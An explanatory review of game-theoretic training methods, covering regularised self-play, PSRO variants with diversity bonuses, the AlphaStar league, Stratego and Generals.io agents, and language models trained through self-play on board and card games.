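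In matching pennies, Hedge can play far from uniformly even against an opponent who tosses a fair coin each round. Suppose the learner uses a step size of $1/\sqrt t$. After $t$ rounds, the opponent has typically shown one side about $\sqrt t$ times more than the other, so the learner's total payoffs for heads and tails differ by about $2\sqrt t$. Multiplying by the step size gives about 2 for any $t$, which means the learner plays one side about 88% of the time. A step size that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt t$ would keep the policy closer to uniform, but regret against some other opponents would then grow faster than $\sqrt T$.

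Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens when both players learn in this way, and their simulations support this. They also find that giving extra weight to recent rounds doesn't help, although it does make strategies converge when each player can see the other's exact probabilities.

### Why designers don't simply keep the average

In a small game, a designer can store the average strategy in a table. Neural networks are harder to average, because averaging two policies' action probabilities isn't the same as mixing the policies. A designer can instead store every past network, or train a second network to imitate the whole history of play.

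Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) note in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a second network in this way, stored two data sets that were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, call policy averaging impractical and resource-intensive. If the current strategy converged, a designer could train one network and use it without averaging.

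### A penalty and a limit on each step

Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, achieves this by adding two terms to the learner's objective. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_i\pi_i\ln(\pi_i/\rho_i)$, which is zero when two strategies are the same and grows as they differ. Write $\pi_t$ for the current strategy and $q_i$ for the payoff of action $i$ against the current opponent. The next strategy is

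$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i\pi_i q_i\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

- The sum is the expected payoff. On its own, it would make the learner jump to a full best response.
- The term with $\tau$ is a penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy $\rho$, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. If $\rho$ is uniform, this is the same as an entropy bonus.
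- The last term limits the update. The smaller the step size $\eta$, the more it costs to move away from the current strategy.

The maximum has a simple formula:

$$\pi_{t+1,i}\;\propto\;\left(\pi_{t,i}\;\rho_i^{\,\tau\eta}\;e^{\eta q_i}\right)^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

With $\tau=0$ this is Hedge, which becomes iterated best response when the step size is unlimited. When $\tau$ is positive, the exponent shrinks the influence of everything learned so far by a small factor each round, which counteracts the overshoot.

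In the matching pennies example, the gap between the learners and the equilibrium grew by about 0.5% a round. Regularising towards a uniform reference, with $\tau=0.1$ and the same step size, shrinks the gap by about 0.5% a round, so it halves every 140 rounds. The limit on the update is necessary too. At $\tau=0.1$, the learners spiral outwards again if the step size is above about 0.2, and with no limit at all the gap grows tenfold in a round.

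Sokota and colleagues prove that the current strategies converge exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum games if the step size is at most $\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. For games with many moves, the proof requires the learner to update its whole plan at once. In their experiments, the strategies still converged when they applied the rule separately in each situation, as a reinforcement learner would.

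*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), later presented a policy gradient method with a convergence proof for such games. Its guarantee is slightly weaker because the strategy that comes close to the regularised equilibrium may be any of those reached during training, not necessarily the last.

### What a fixed penalty costs

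The strategies converge to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which differs from the equilibrium of the original game. If the reference is uniform, economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player plays action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{q_i/\tau}$. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being played.

In the uneven-stakes game, where rock beating scissors pays 2, the equilibrium depends on the penalty as follows.

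| Penalty $\tau$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Worst-case loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.235 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.248 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

Training against a frozen opponent with an entropy bonus produced proportions unrelated to the equilibrium, but here both players adjust, and the formula relates their proportions to it. If paper is about twice as likely as scissors, its payoff must be about $\tau\ln 2$ higher. As $\tau$ shrinks, the actions' payoffs must become nearly equal, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium. With $n$ actions, neither player can gain more than $\tau\ln n$ by switching strategy.

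Training with a tiny penalty from the start is slow. The largest safe step size shrinks along with $\tau$, so the upper bound on the number of rounds needed grows as $1/\tau^2$. In matching pennies, the divergence from equilibrium halves within about 70 rounds at $\tau=0.1$ and within about 7,000 at $\tau=0.01$. Starting with a large penalty and reducing it during training is quicker.

The alternative is to keep the penalty and change the reference strategy. In the uneven-stakes game with $\tau=0.1$, learners that start with a uniform reference settle on a strategy with a worst-case loss of 0.034. Using that strategy as the new reference and training again lowers the loss to 0.005, and repeating this once more lowers it to 0.001.

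Perolat and colleagues prove that this sequence reaches an equilibrium of the original game if the learners solve each regularised game exactly. Each repetition reduces the strategies' divergence from equilibrium, but exploitability can still rise, as Kubíček and colleagues note for their version. With $\tau=1$ in the uneven-stakes game, the loss rises from 0.133 to 0.157 after the first change of reference, even though the divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.037 to 0.025.

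In practice, networks never solve each stage exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has proved that magnetic mirror descent itself converges when the penalty shrinks or the reference changes during training.

### Regularised Nash dynamics and Stratego

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, builds on the moving reference. It leaves the learning rule alone and puts the penalty into the rewards. If player $i$ plays action $a_i$ and the opponent plays $a_j$, player $i$ receives

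$$r_i(a_i,a_j)-\tau\ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\tau\ln\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\rho_j(a_j)}.$$

A player who uses an action twice as often as the reference does pays $\tau\ln 2$ to the opponent each time. The payments cancel, so the game remains zero-sum. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Set the reference, which is uniform at first.
2. Train both players on the altered rewards until their strategies settle.
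3. Make the result the new reference.

DeepMind scaled this method to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent, DeepNash. The self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that DeepNash reached third place on the online platform Gravon and won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs.

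A later program, Ataraxos, did much better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

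Ataraxos trains against its current self or very recent versions, without averaging past policies. The penalty and the size of the updates both start large and shrink together over training. The program stayed weak when the researchers reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost most of its randomness, it stopped learning, and it often became easy to exploit. This is the drift towards a pure strategy described in earlier sections, and the designers controlled it with the penalty.

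Ataraxos trained for one week on 16 graphics processors, which cost a few thousand dollars. That was about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost, with 1/30 of the self-play games. These figures are weak evidence of how magnetic mirror descent compares with R-NaD, because Ataraxos also had a much faster simulator and a different network. Ataraxos also searches before each move, sampling possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and playing 1,000 continuations. It then chooses its move with one more regularised update, applied only to the current position.

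Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result without search in a real-time strategy game with hidden territory. They trained an agent using PPO with an entropy bonus, always playing against the current policy. PPO also limits each update by clipping, so this method has rough equivalents of all three terms in the formula above. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks and beat the strongest human player 189–67.

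Straka and colleagues still used a form of averaging, deploying a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early stage of training, this averaged network was stronger than the latest network by an average of 65 Elo points in head-to-head games, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that it retains the ability to play against opponents that the latest network has stopped meeting. Averaging parameters takes almost no extra computation, but the result isn't the average strategy in the no-regret theorems, so their guarantees don't apply to it.

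### A comparison on five large games

Strong play against humans doesn't show how well a program would do against a worst-case opponent. Rudolph and colleagues measured this worst-case performance, or exploitability, exactly for deep-learning methods in five games with millions of situations each. Until then, researchers had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker or relied on matches between agents, which are hard to interpret when strategies beat each other in cycles.

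One game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

The comparison covered seven algorithms. PPO, the related method PPG, and magnetic mirror descent are general-purpose policy gradient methods, run in plain self-play. The others were NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, based on double oracle; ESCHER, based on regret minimisation; and R-NaD. All used networks of the same size. For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the five best settings again with ten new seeds. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

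The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly in every game, and PSRO in most.

The trained agents also played each other, with each method using the setting that gave it the lowest exploitability. The table shows PPO's average payoff per game when it plays each seat half the time, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

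| Game | Situations (millions) | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Liar's dice has no draws, so 0.09 means winning about 55% of games and 0.49 about 75%. The three policy gradient methods were always within 0.03 of each other.

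PSRO's only real success was in dark Hex, where some runs reached an exact equilibrium. The value of that game is 1, so the first player can win every time. A mixture that always wins must consist of pure strategies that always win, so the first player doesn't need to mix. Such a game should be easier for best-response methods than the other four.

PPO had usually appeared in this literature as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers expected it to fail and didn't tune it well. Good settings also use more entropy regularisation than single-agent problems usually need, and Rudolph and colleagues started their tuning from the value that had worked for magnetic mirror descent. In MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota adds that the field hadn't done the engineering needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously.

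### What this does to the case against self-play

These results show that training only against the current opponent can work even when good play requires mixing, contrary to a common argument against self-play. They are consistent with the argument about best responses, because regularised self-play takes smaller steps than iterated best response, adds a penalty, and lets the opponent change while the learner trains. A learner that takes a small step towards paper soon faces an opponent that plays slightly more scissors, so the payoff of paper falls before the learner's policy becomes pure paper. With a frozen opponent, the payoff of paper doesn't fall during training.

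The penalty can also help players try more of the strategy space. In the four-action game, iterated best response from rock never tries the fourth action, which beats each of the others by 0.25. Under regularised self-play with a uniform reference, rock, paper and scissors all keep some probability, so the fourth action earns more than any of them. The players settle on using it 80% of the time with $\tau=0.1$ and 98% of the time with $\tau=0.05$.

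Random variation is less useful when a strategy needs many correct moves in a row. In the real-time strategy game, a new agent playing almost at random rarely captured the opponent's base, so Straka and colleagues had to start training with the two bases close together and gradually move them apart. With an entropy bonus alone, the agent wouldn't have found the winning plans. Results against humans also don't show whether an opponent trained specifically to beat one of these agents would find a weakness, as one did with KataGo.

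Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't proved that general-purpose methods are better. Four of their five games are very similar. They tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, so later variants such as Anytime PSRO and Self-Play PSRO might do better. They tuned each method around its default settings, so they could have missed good settings far from the defaults. Early experiments suggested that every method keeps improving beyond 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

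Kubíček and colleagues provide some evidence from games with a continuous range of actions, such as bet sizes. Their regularised self-play method represents a strategy as a mixture of a few bell curves. In games with several moves, it matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. PSRO came closer to equilibrium in a one-shot game whose equilibrium mixes over infinitely many actions. This is because PSRO adds a strategy to its mixture in every iteration, while the number of bell curves is fixed in advance.

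## Rewarding difference and training against varied opponents

Basic PSRO adds whichever strategy earns the most against the current mixture, so it can miss a strategy that good play needs. Suppose the population in the four-action game is rock and paper. The equilibrium of the restricted game is then to always play paper. Scissors earns 1 against paper and the fourth action earns 0.25, so scissors joins the population, although the fourth action alone would solve the game. Designers have tried giving the learner extra reward for differing from the strategies it already has, and changing the opponents it trains against.

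### Training agents against opponents they already beat

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that can punish weak opponents as well as avoid losing. Double oracle stops once its population contains an equilibrium, because no response then earns more than the value of the game. Their "rectified" method, which won the Blotto comparison described earlier, can keep going:

1. Find the equilibrium weights of the stored agents.
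2. Take each agent with a positive weight and train it further against the stored agents that it beats or draws with, in proportion to their weights.
3. Add the resulting agents to the population.

This training maximises a quantity that they call effective diversity. If $A_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$ and $p$ holds the equilibrium weights, it is

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max(A_{ij},0).$$

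The measure $d$ counts only wins between agents that have positive weight in the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors there are three winning pairs, each with weight 1/9, so $d=\tfrac13$. If the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper and $d=0$, even though the two strategies are different. An agent that differs from the others only in how it loses does not increase $d$.

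Training agents against opponents they already beat can keep a population varied. Suppose the population consists of unreliable versions of rock, paper and scissors, each with only a slight edge over the one it normally beats. Training the rock agent against scissors makes it a more reliable rock, while training it against paper would make it more like scissors. If all three trained against the agents that beat them, they would move towards the middle and become nearly identical. In Differentiable Lotto, the rectified method was the only one whose gamescape (the set of payoff profiles the population can produce) grew at every iteration.

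The same rule fails in the four-action game. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, the rock agent trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture, the fourth action earns 0.25 and paper earns 0, so the rock agent doesn't change. The paper and scissors agents don't change either, and training stops without trying the fourth action. Plain double oracle would have found it at this point. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, describe this failure in a version where the fourth action wins by 0.4. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves also note that if every agent has a narrow flaw that no other agent shares, the method will fill the population with specialists that each exploit one flaw.

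### Measuring variety with a determinant

Perez Nieves and colleagues reward variety regardless of who wins. They describe each strategy by its row of payoffs and measure how much the rows differ in direction.

Against rock, paper and scissors, rock's row is (0, −1, 1) and paper's is (1, 0, −1). Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up gives 2 for rock with itself, 2 for paper with itself and −1 for rock with paper. The determinant of these products is

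$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=2\times2-(-1)^2=3,$$

which is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. If a strategy that plays rock 98% of the time and paper 2% takes paper's place, the rows are almost parallel and the determinant falls to 0.0012. For two identical strategies it is zero.

To score a whole population, Perez Nieves and colleagues imagine drawing a random subset of it, with probability proportional to the subset's determinant. Similar strategies rarely appear together in such a draw, so a varied population gives larger subsets on average. The average size is the diversity score. With rock and paper, the empty set has weight 1, each single strategy has weight 2 and the pair has weight 3. The average size is (2 + 2 + 2 × 3)/8 = 1.25. If $L$ is the matrix of products for the whole population, the general formula is

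$$\text{diversity}=\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(I-(L+I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

| Population | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0.67 |
| Rock and an exact copy | 0.80 |
| Rock and paper | 1.25 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 1.50 |

The copy still raises the score a little, so the measure gives duplicates little credit rather than none. In training, a new strategy maximises its expected payoff against the opponents' mixture plus $\tau$ times the score of the enlarged population, where $\tau$ is the weight given to variety.

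Perez Nieves and colleagues tested this on tables of results between agents from 28 games. On a table of 888 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar project, their method brought exploitability close to zero with fewer than 50 strategies, while the other methods levelled off. Across the 28 games, it did at least as well as the earlier PSRO variants. These tests start from a finished table, so a new strategy is a mixture of existing agents. They show that the measure helps to choose among known strategies, which is easier than discovering one.

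### Difference in behaviour and difference in results

The determinant looks only at results. Two policies can behave quite differently and still get the same results against every opponent met so far, while in a maze one changed turn can decide whether an agent gets out at all. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, therefore reward both kinds of difference:

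$$\text{payoff}+\lambda_1\,(\text{difference in behaviour})+\lambda_2\,(\text{difference in results}).$$

Behavioural difference compares how often the new policy and the current mixture reach each situation and take each action there. Nobody can compute this exactly in a large game, so Liu and colleagues approximate it. They train a network to match the outputs of a random network on the situations and actions that the current mixture produces. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar situations and actions, and the new policy gets a bonus equal to the error.

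Response diversity measures difference in results as the squared distance from the new policy's payoff row to the gamescape. In the four-action game, with rock and paper stored on both sides, scissors has the row (−1, 1) and a squared distance of 4.5, while the fourth action has the row (0.25, 0.25) and a squared distance of 0.5. The bonus therefore strengthens the existing preference for scissors. Behavioural difference doesn't distinguish the two candidates, because the population has played neither.

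Their own experiments include one where the bonuses failed, in a game with nine hills on a plane where a good mixture has to cover all of them. The baseline was Pipeline PSRO, a PSRO variant that trains several best responses in parallel.

| Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | 0.547 |
| Rectified responses | 0.549 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 |
| Pipeline PSRO with the determinant measure | 0.132 |
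| Pipeline PSRO with response diversity | 0.138 |
| Pipeline PSRO with behavioural diversity | 0.411 |
| Pipeline PSRO with both | 0.133 |

No diversity term improved on Pipeline PSRO, and behavioural diversity alone tripled its exploitability. Liu and colleagues reply that exploitability is the wrong measure because it scores the equilibrium mixture of the restricted game, which depends on the strategies in the opponent's population. If player 1 has all three moves of rock-paper-scissors and player 2 has only rock, player 1's equilibrium strategy is to always play paper. That strategy is badly exploitable, even though player 1 has all the moves it needs to play perfectly.

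They propose scoring a population by its best mixture against an opponent who may use any strategy. Wang, Ma and Wellman recommend the same measure with the sign reversed. On this measure, Pipeline PSRO with both diversity bonuses beat plain Pipeline PSRO against test opponents of all five strengths, but only slightly. Against the strongest opponents it scored −0.122, compared with −0.125 for plain Pipeline PSRO and −0.546 for ordinary PSRO. The objection to exploitability is fair, but on either measure the bonuses account for very little of the improvement over ordinary PSRO.

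The bonuses looked better in a simulated eleven-a-side football game. Agents trained with both bonuses had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents and won about 60% of their matches against agents trained with the other methods. Football is too large a game to measure worst-case play exactly, so this result is about general strength.

The designer also has to choose a weight for each bonus. In the game with nine hills, Liu and colleagues tried each bonus alone at several weights. Raising one bonus's weight from 75 to 750 increased exploitability from 0.15 to 0.42, and raising the other's from 10 to 50 increased it from 0.16 to 0.31. They tuned the weights extensively and lowered them during training. A designer who can't measure exploitability has to choose the weights without such comparisons.

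### Why a larger gamescape can be the wrong goal

Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that their method always enlarges the gamescape. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for making a population's best mixture less exploitable.

In the four-action game, for example, suppose both players have stored only rock. Paper earns 1 against rock and the fourth action earns 0.25, so adding paper stretches player 1's gamescape from the single point 0 to the interval from 0 to 1, while adding the fourth action stretches it only to 0.25. But the best mixture of rock and paper loses ⅓ a round to a worst-case opponent, and a player who has the fourth action loses nothing. If player 1 has already stored rock and paper, adding the fourth action cuts the worst-case loss from ⅓ to zero but leaves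 the gamescape unchanged, because 0.25 already lies inside the interval.

Rewarding an agent for enlarging the gamescape can also reward it for losing. Scissors earns −1 against rock, which stretches the gamescape as far as paper's +1 does. Yao and colleagues suspect that this is why Liu and colleagues switch on response diversity only late in each policy's training. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a badly initialised policy would otherwise drift towards worse rewards.

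Yao and colleagues reward distance from the policies themselves instead. Their policy hull is the set of all mixtures of stored policies, and a new policy maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\text{hull}}\operatorname{dist}(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's current mixture. Yao and colleagues describe a policy by the probability that its own choices lead to each situation and action, since these numbers, unlike action probabilities, average correctly when policies are mixed.

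Enlarging the hull can never make the population's best mixture more exploitable, which is a better guarantee than the gamescape offers. It is still weak because enlarging the hull may not make the mixture less exploitable. For example, a strategy that resigns on the first move also lies outside the hull, but adding it doesn't help. The payoff term has to keep such strategies out, so the weight $\lambda$ matters here too.

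### Choosing an addition by its effect on the population

Global PSRO, from the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on population expansion, trains several candidate strategies, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate.

The case for this starts with a limit on ordinary PSRO. Take any rule that picks the training mixture from the payoffs among stored strategies alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every size $N$ there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies on which PSRO with this rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Fictitious play, double oracle and projected replicator dynamics all use rules of this kind. On some of these games a different rule would finish within $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of strategies that the equilibrium uses. That rule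 needs payoffs from the whole game, which nobody has in a large one, so Global PSRO estimates the relevant part:

1. Take one mixture from an ordinary rule and draw the others at random, uniformly over all possible mixtures of the stored strategies.
2. Train a single network that receives a mixture as input and learns a response to each of them.
3. For each response, let a no-regret learner reweight the enlarged population while a second network learns to beat it. The second network's winnings estimate the exploitability of the population's best mixture.
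4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opposing strategy that the second network learned against it.

Random mixtures work because each best response stays best over a region of mixtures. In the four-action game, the fourth action is the best response to 3/16 of all mixtures of rock, paper and scissors, so ten random mixtures have an 87% chance of including at least one that leads to it. The fourth action is then chosen because it brings exploitability to zero. The population has to contain rock, paper and scissors first, since the fourth action isn't the best response to any mixture of only two of them.

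Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on several card and dice games, giving each method the same total number of training steps, including those that Global PSRO uses for estimates. The largest game was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The table gives the estimated exploitability of each population's best mixture, averaged over four runs. NeuPL, a 2022 method, stores the whole population in one network, and AlphaRank weights strategies by an evolutionary ranking.

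| Method | 19 million steps | 77 million steps | 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| The same with Yao and colleagues' bonus | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| The same with Yao and colleagues' bonus | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
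| NeuPL, AlphaRank weights | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO ended with about a third of the exploitability of its closest competitor, although NeuPL was ahead early on. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO with equilibrium weights did as well or slightly better, since a few strategies already cover most of the game.

The comparison also tests whether rewarding difference helps. Zhang and colleagues ran Yao and colleagues' bonus for difference with four weighting rules, two of which are in the table. Halfway through training, PSRO with the bonus was behind PSRO without it under all four rules. By the end, it was ahead under three, by 0.02 to 0.08. The bonus seems to slow early progress and sometimes improve the final result, depending on the weighting rule.

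Zhang and colleagues also added a small bonus for difference to Global PSRO, with a random weight between 0 and 0.1 for each candidate. This helped most in Leduc poker and gave small or inconsistent gains elsewhere. The selection step makes such a bonus safer, because a candidate that is different but useless is not selected. The two most damaging changes they tried were choosing among the same candidates at random and training only against the ordinary rule's mixture.

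### Sampling opponents and the AlphaStar league

Large projects have mostly got their variety from the choice of opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hidden information and about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

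AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours past opponents that the learner struggles against. If the learner beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with probability proportional to $f(x_B)$. The usual choice was $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest opponents. With $p=1$, a learner that beats three past players 90%, 50% and 10% of the time meets them in 7%, 33% and 60% of its games. With $p=2$, it meets them in 1%, 23% and 76%. Learners that were struggling used $f(x)=x(1-x)$ instead, which favours even matches and gives 21%, 58% and 21% in this example.

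Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. Elo measures strength against a set of test agents. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw from past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
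| Prioritised draw from past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version gave almost the highest Elo rating, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. Adding prioritised games against past opponents removed most of the forgetting but hardly changed the rating, so Elo alone would hardly have shown the benefit of including them.

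The full system was a league of twelve learning agents, four for each race, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a shared pool:

- The three main agents are the ones that Vinyals and colleagues wanted to deploy. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against prioritised past players, and the other 15% largely against old opponents that they had forgotten how to beat.
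- The three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- The six league exploiters played against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter may itself be easy to beat, because its purpose is to give the main agents a problem to solve. The designers periodically reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so that the exploiters would look for new attacks instead of refining old ones.

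Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain means winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit, as its score against the other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Human data made an even larger difference. Without any, the agent reached a rating of 149. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020, adding a penalty for straying from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following build orders sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries air units, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make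 air units work well. The exploiters therefore began their search from strategies that people had already invented.

After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players. The main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder. The equilibrium mixture of the league put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that training wasn't cycling through the same strategies. But opponents on the ladder didn't know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues say the matches don't measure how well the agents would do against someone who could play them repeatedly.

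AlphaStar's results seem to contradict the rectified method, because its main agents trained hardest against the opponents that beat them. Perez Nieves and colleagues call this the opposite finding. But the two methods produce different things. Balduzzi and colleagues keep the whole population and play a mixture of it, so each member can specialise. Vinyals and colleagues deployed one network per race, and each had to cope with every opponent on its own.

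Later work has reduced the compute needed to train populations. The self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues puts methods that keep training every member of the population, instead of freezing each one after its turn, in a separate family. NeuPL also lets members share what they learn, and in the Goofspiel comparison it ended ahead of ordinary PSRO under all four weighting rules. The Stratego program Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent reached the top of their games with regularised self-play and no exploiters. Neither result shows whether AlphaStar needed its league, because StarCraft is much harder to explore.

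## Language models trained against fixed and changing opponents

A language model can also play a game by writing its reasoning and its move as text. Its strategy is a probability distribution over everything it might write in a given situation. If the opponent and the scoring rule stay fixed, the averaging argument still holds, so the model can maximize its expected reward by always writing the text with the highest expected reward.

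Variety of play is harder to measure in language models because many different texts can lead to the same move. The amount of randomness also depends on the temperature, a setting that people can change after training. Lowering it makes the most likely words even more likely.

Some language models hardly vary their play to begin with. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested six models against four simple programs, with 200 games for each pairing, and measured how much the sequences of moves varied against each opponent. Many of the models repeated themselves a great deal even though they played badly. Strong players may have good reason to repeat the best move, but that doesn't explain the repetition by weak ones.

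### Board and card games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game for 400 steps, with one model playing both seats. For comparison, they also trained models against three fixed opponents: a random player and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player failed altogether. Training against the two language models helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

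The learner facing Gemini won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play learner won between 51% and 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier at all three points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the first learner was exploiting a static opponent. The win rates alone can't establish that, because the first learner's would also rise if it were improving generally, and a self-play learner cycling through strategies could stay near 50% against its recent self. Models trained against fixed opponents also gained less on other games and on reasoning tests, which is better evidence. The study didn't measure how varied the play was.

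Self-play could also collapse, but in a different way. The learning rule compares each result with a running average, and the two seats of a game can have different averages. Without a separate average for each seat, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, even though its opponent kept changing.

*MARSHAL* (2025) also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. A model trained against the expert only on Kuhn poker scored zero in most of the other games, which the researchers call "strategic mode collapse". The model failed to transfer skill between games, but this result doesn't show whether it still bluffed at a sensible rate in poker. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model writes search questions and another answers them. When the question-writer stayed fixed, the answerer's reward soon levelled off near 0.9, which left it little to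 learn from. Training both models gave the highest average score.

A well-matched opponent may help whether or not it changes. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, had a small language model, Qwen2-7B, play each of six games 1,000 times against one opponent. The opponent was a random player, a search program at one of six strengths, or the model itself. They scored each move by how often it led to a win and trained the model to prefer moves that scored well.

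The model won 57% of its games against the random player, and its win rate against the search programs fell from 35% to 5% as they got stronger. Games against itself produced the most moves to learn from and the best balance of good and bad ones. Training on these self-play games gave the best results, raising the average win rate against four test opponents from 32% to 50%. The amount of data wasn't the reason, because copying examples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse.

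The opponent in this experiment stayed fixed during training, even in self-play, because the model played all its games before training began. The benefit must therefore have come from the opponent's similar strength. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, with each new model playing the one before it. The third model did slightly worse than the second. The researchers suggest that repeated training had narrowed its range of strategies, but they didn't measure this.

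These studies don't test whether a model mixes in the right proportions. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) comes closer by testing models on Kuhn poker, where good play requires bluffing some of the time. After learning from example games, with no further reinforcement learning, Google's Gemma 4 scored zero on the study's measure of how much an adversary can exploit a model. The researchers think the examples passed on the equilibrium mixture. But they found that learning from examples generally made models easier to exploit across their games, so this may not work elsewhere.

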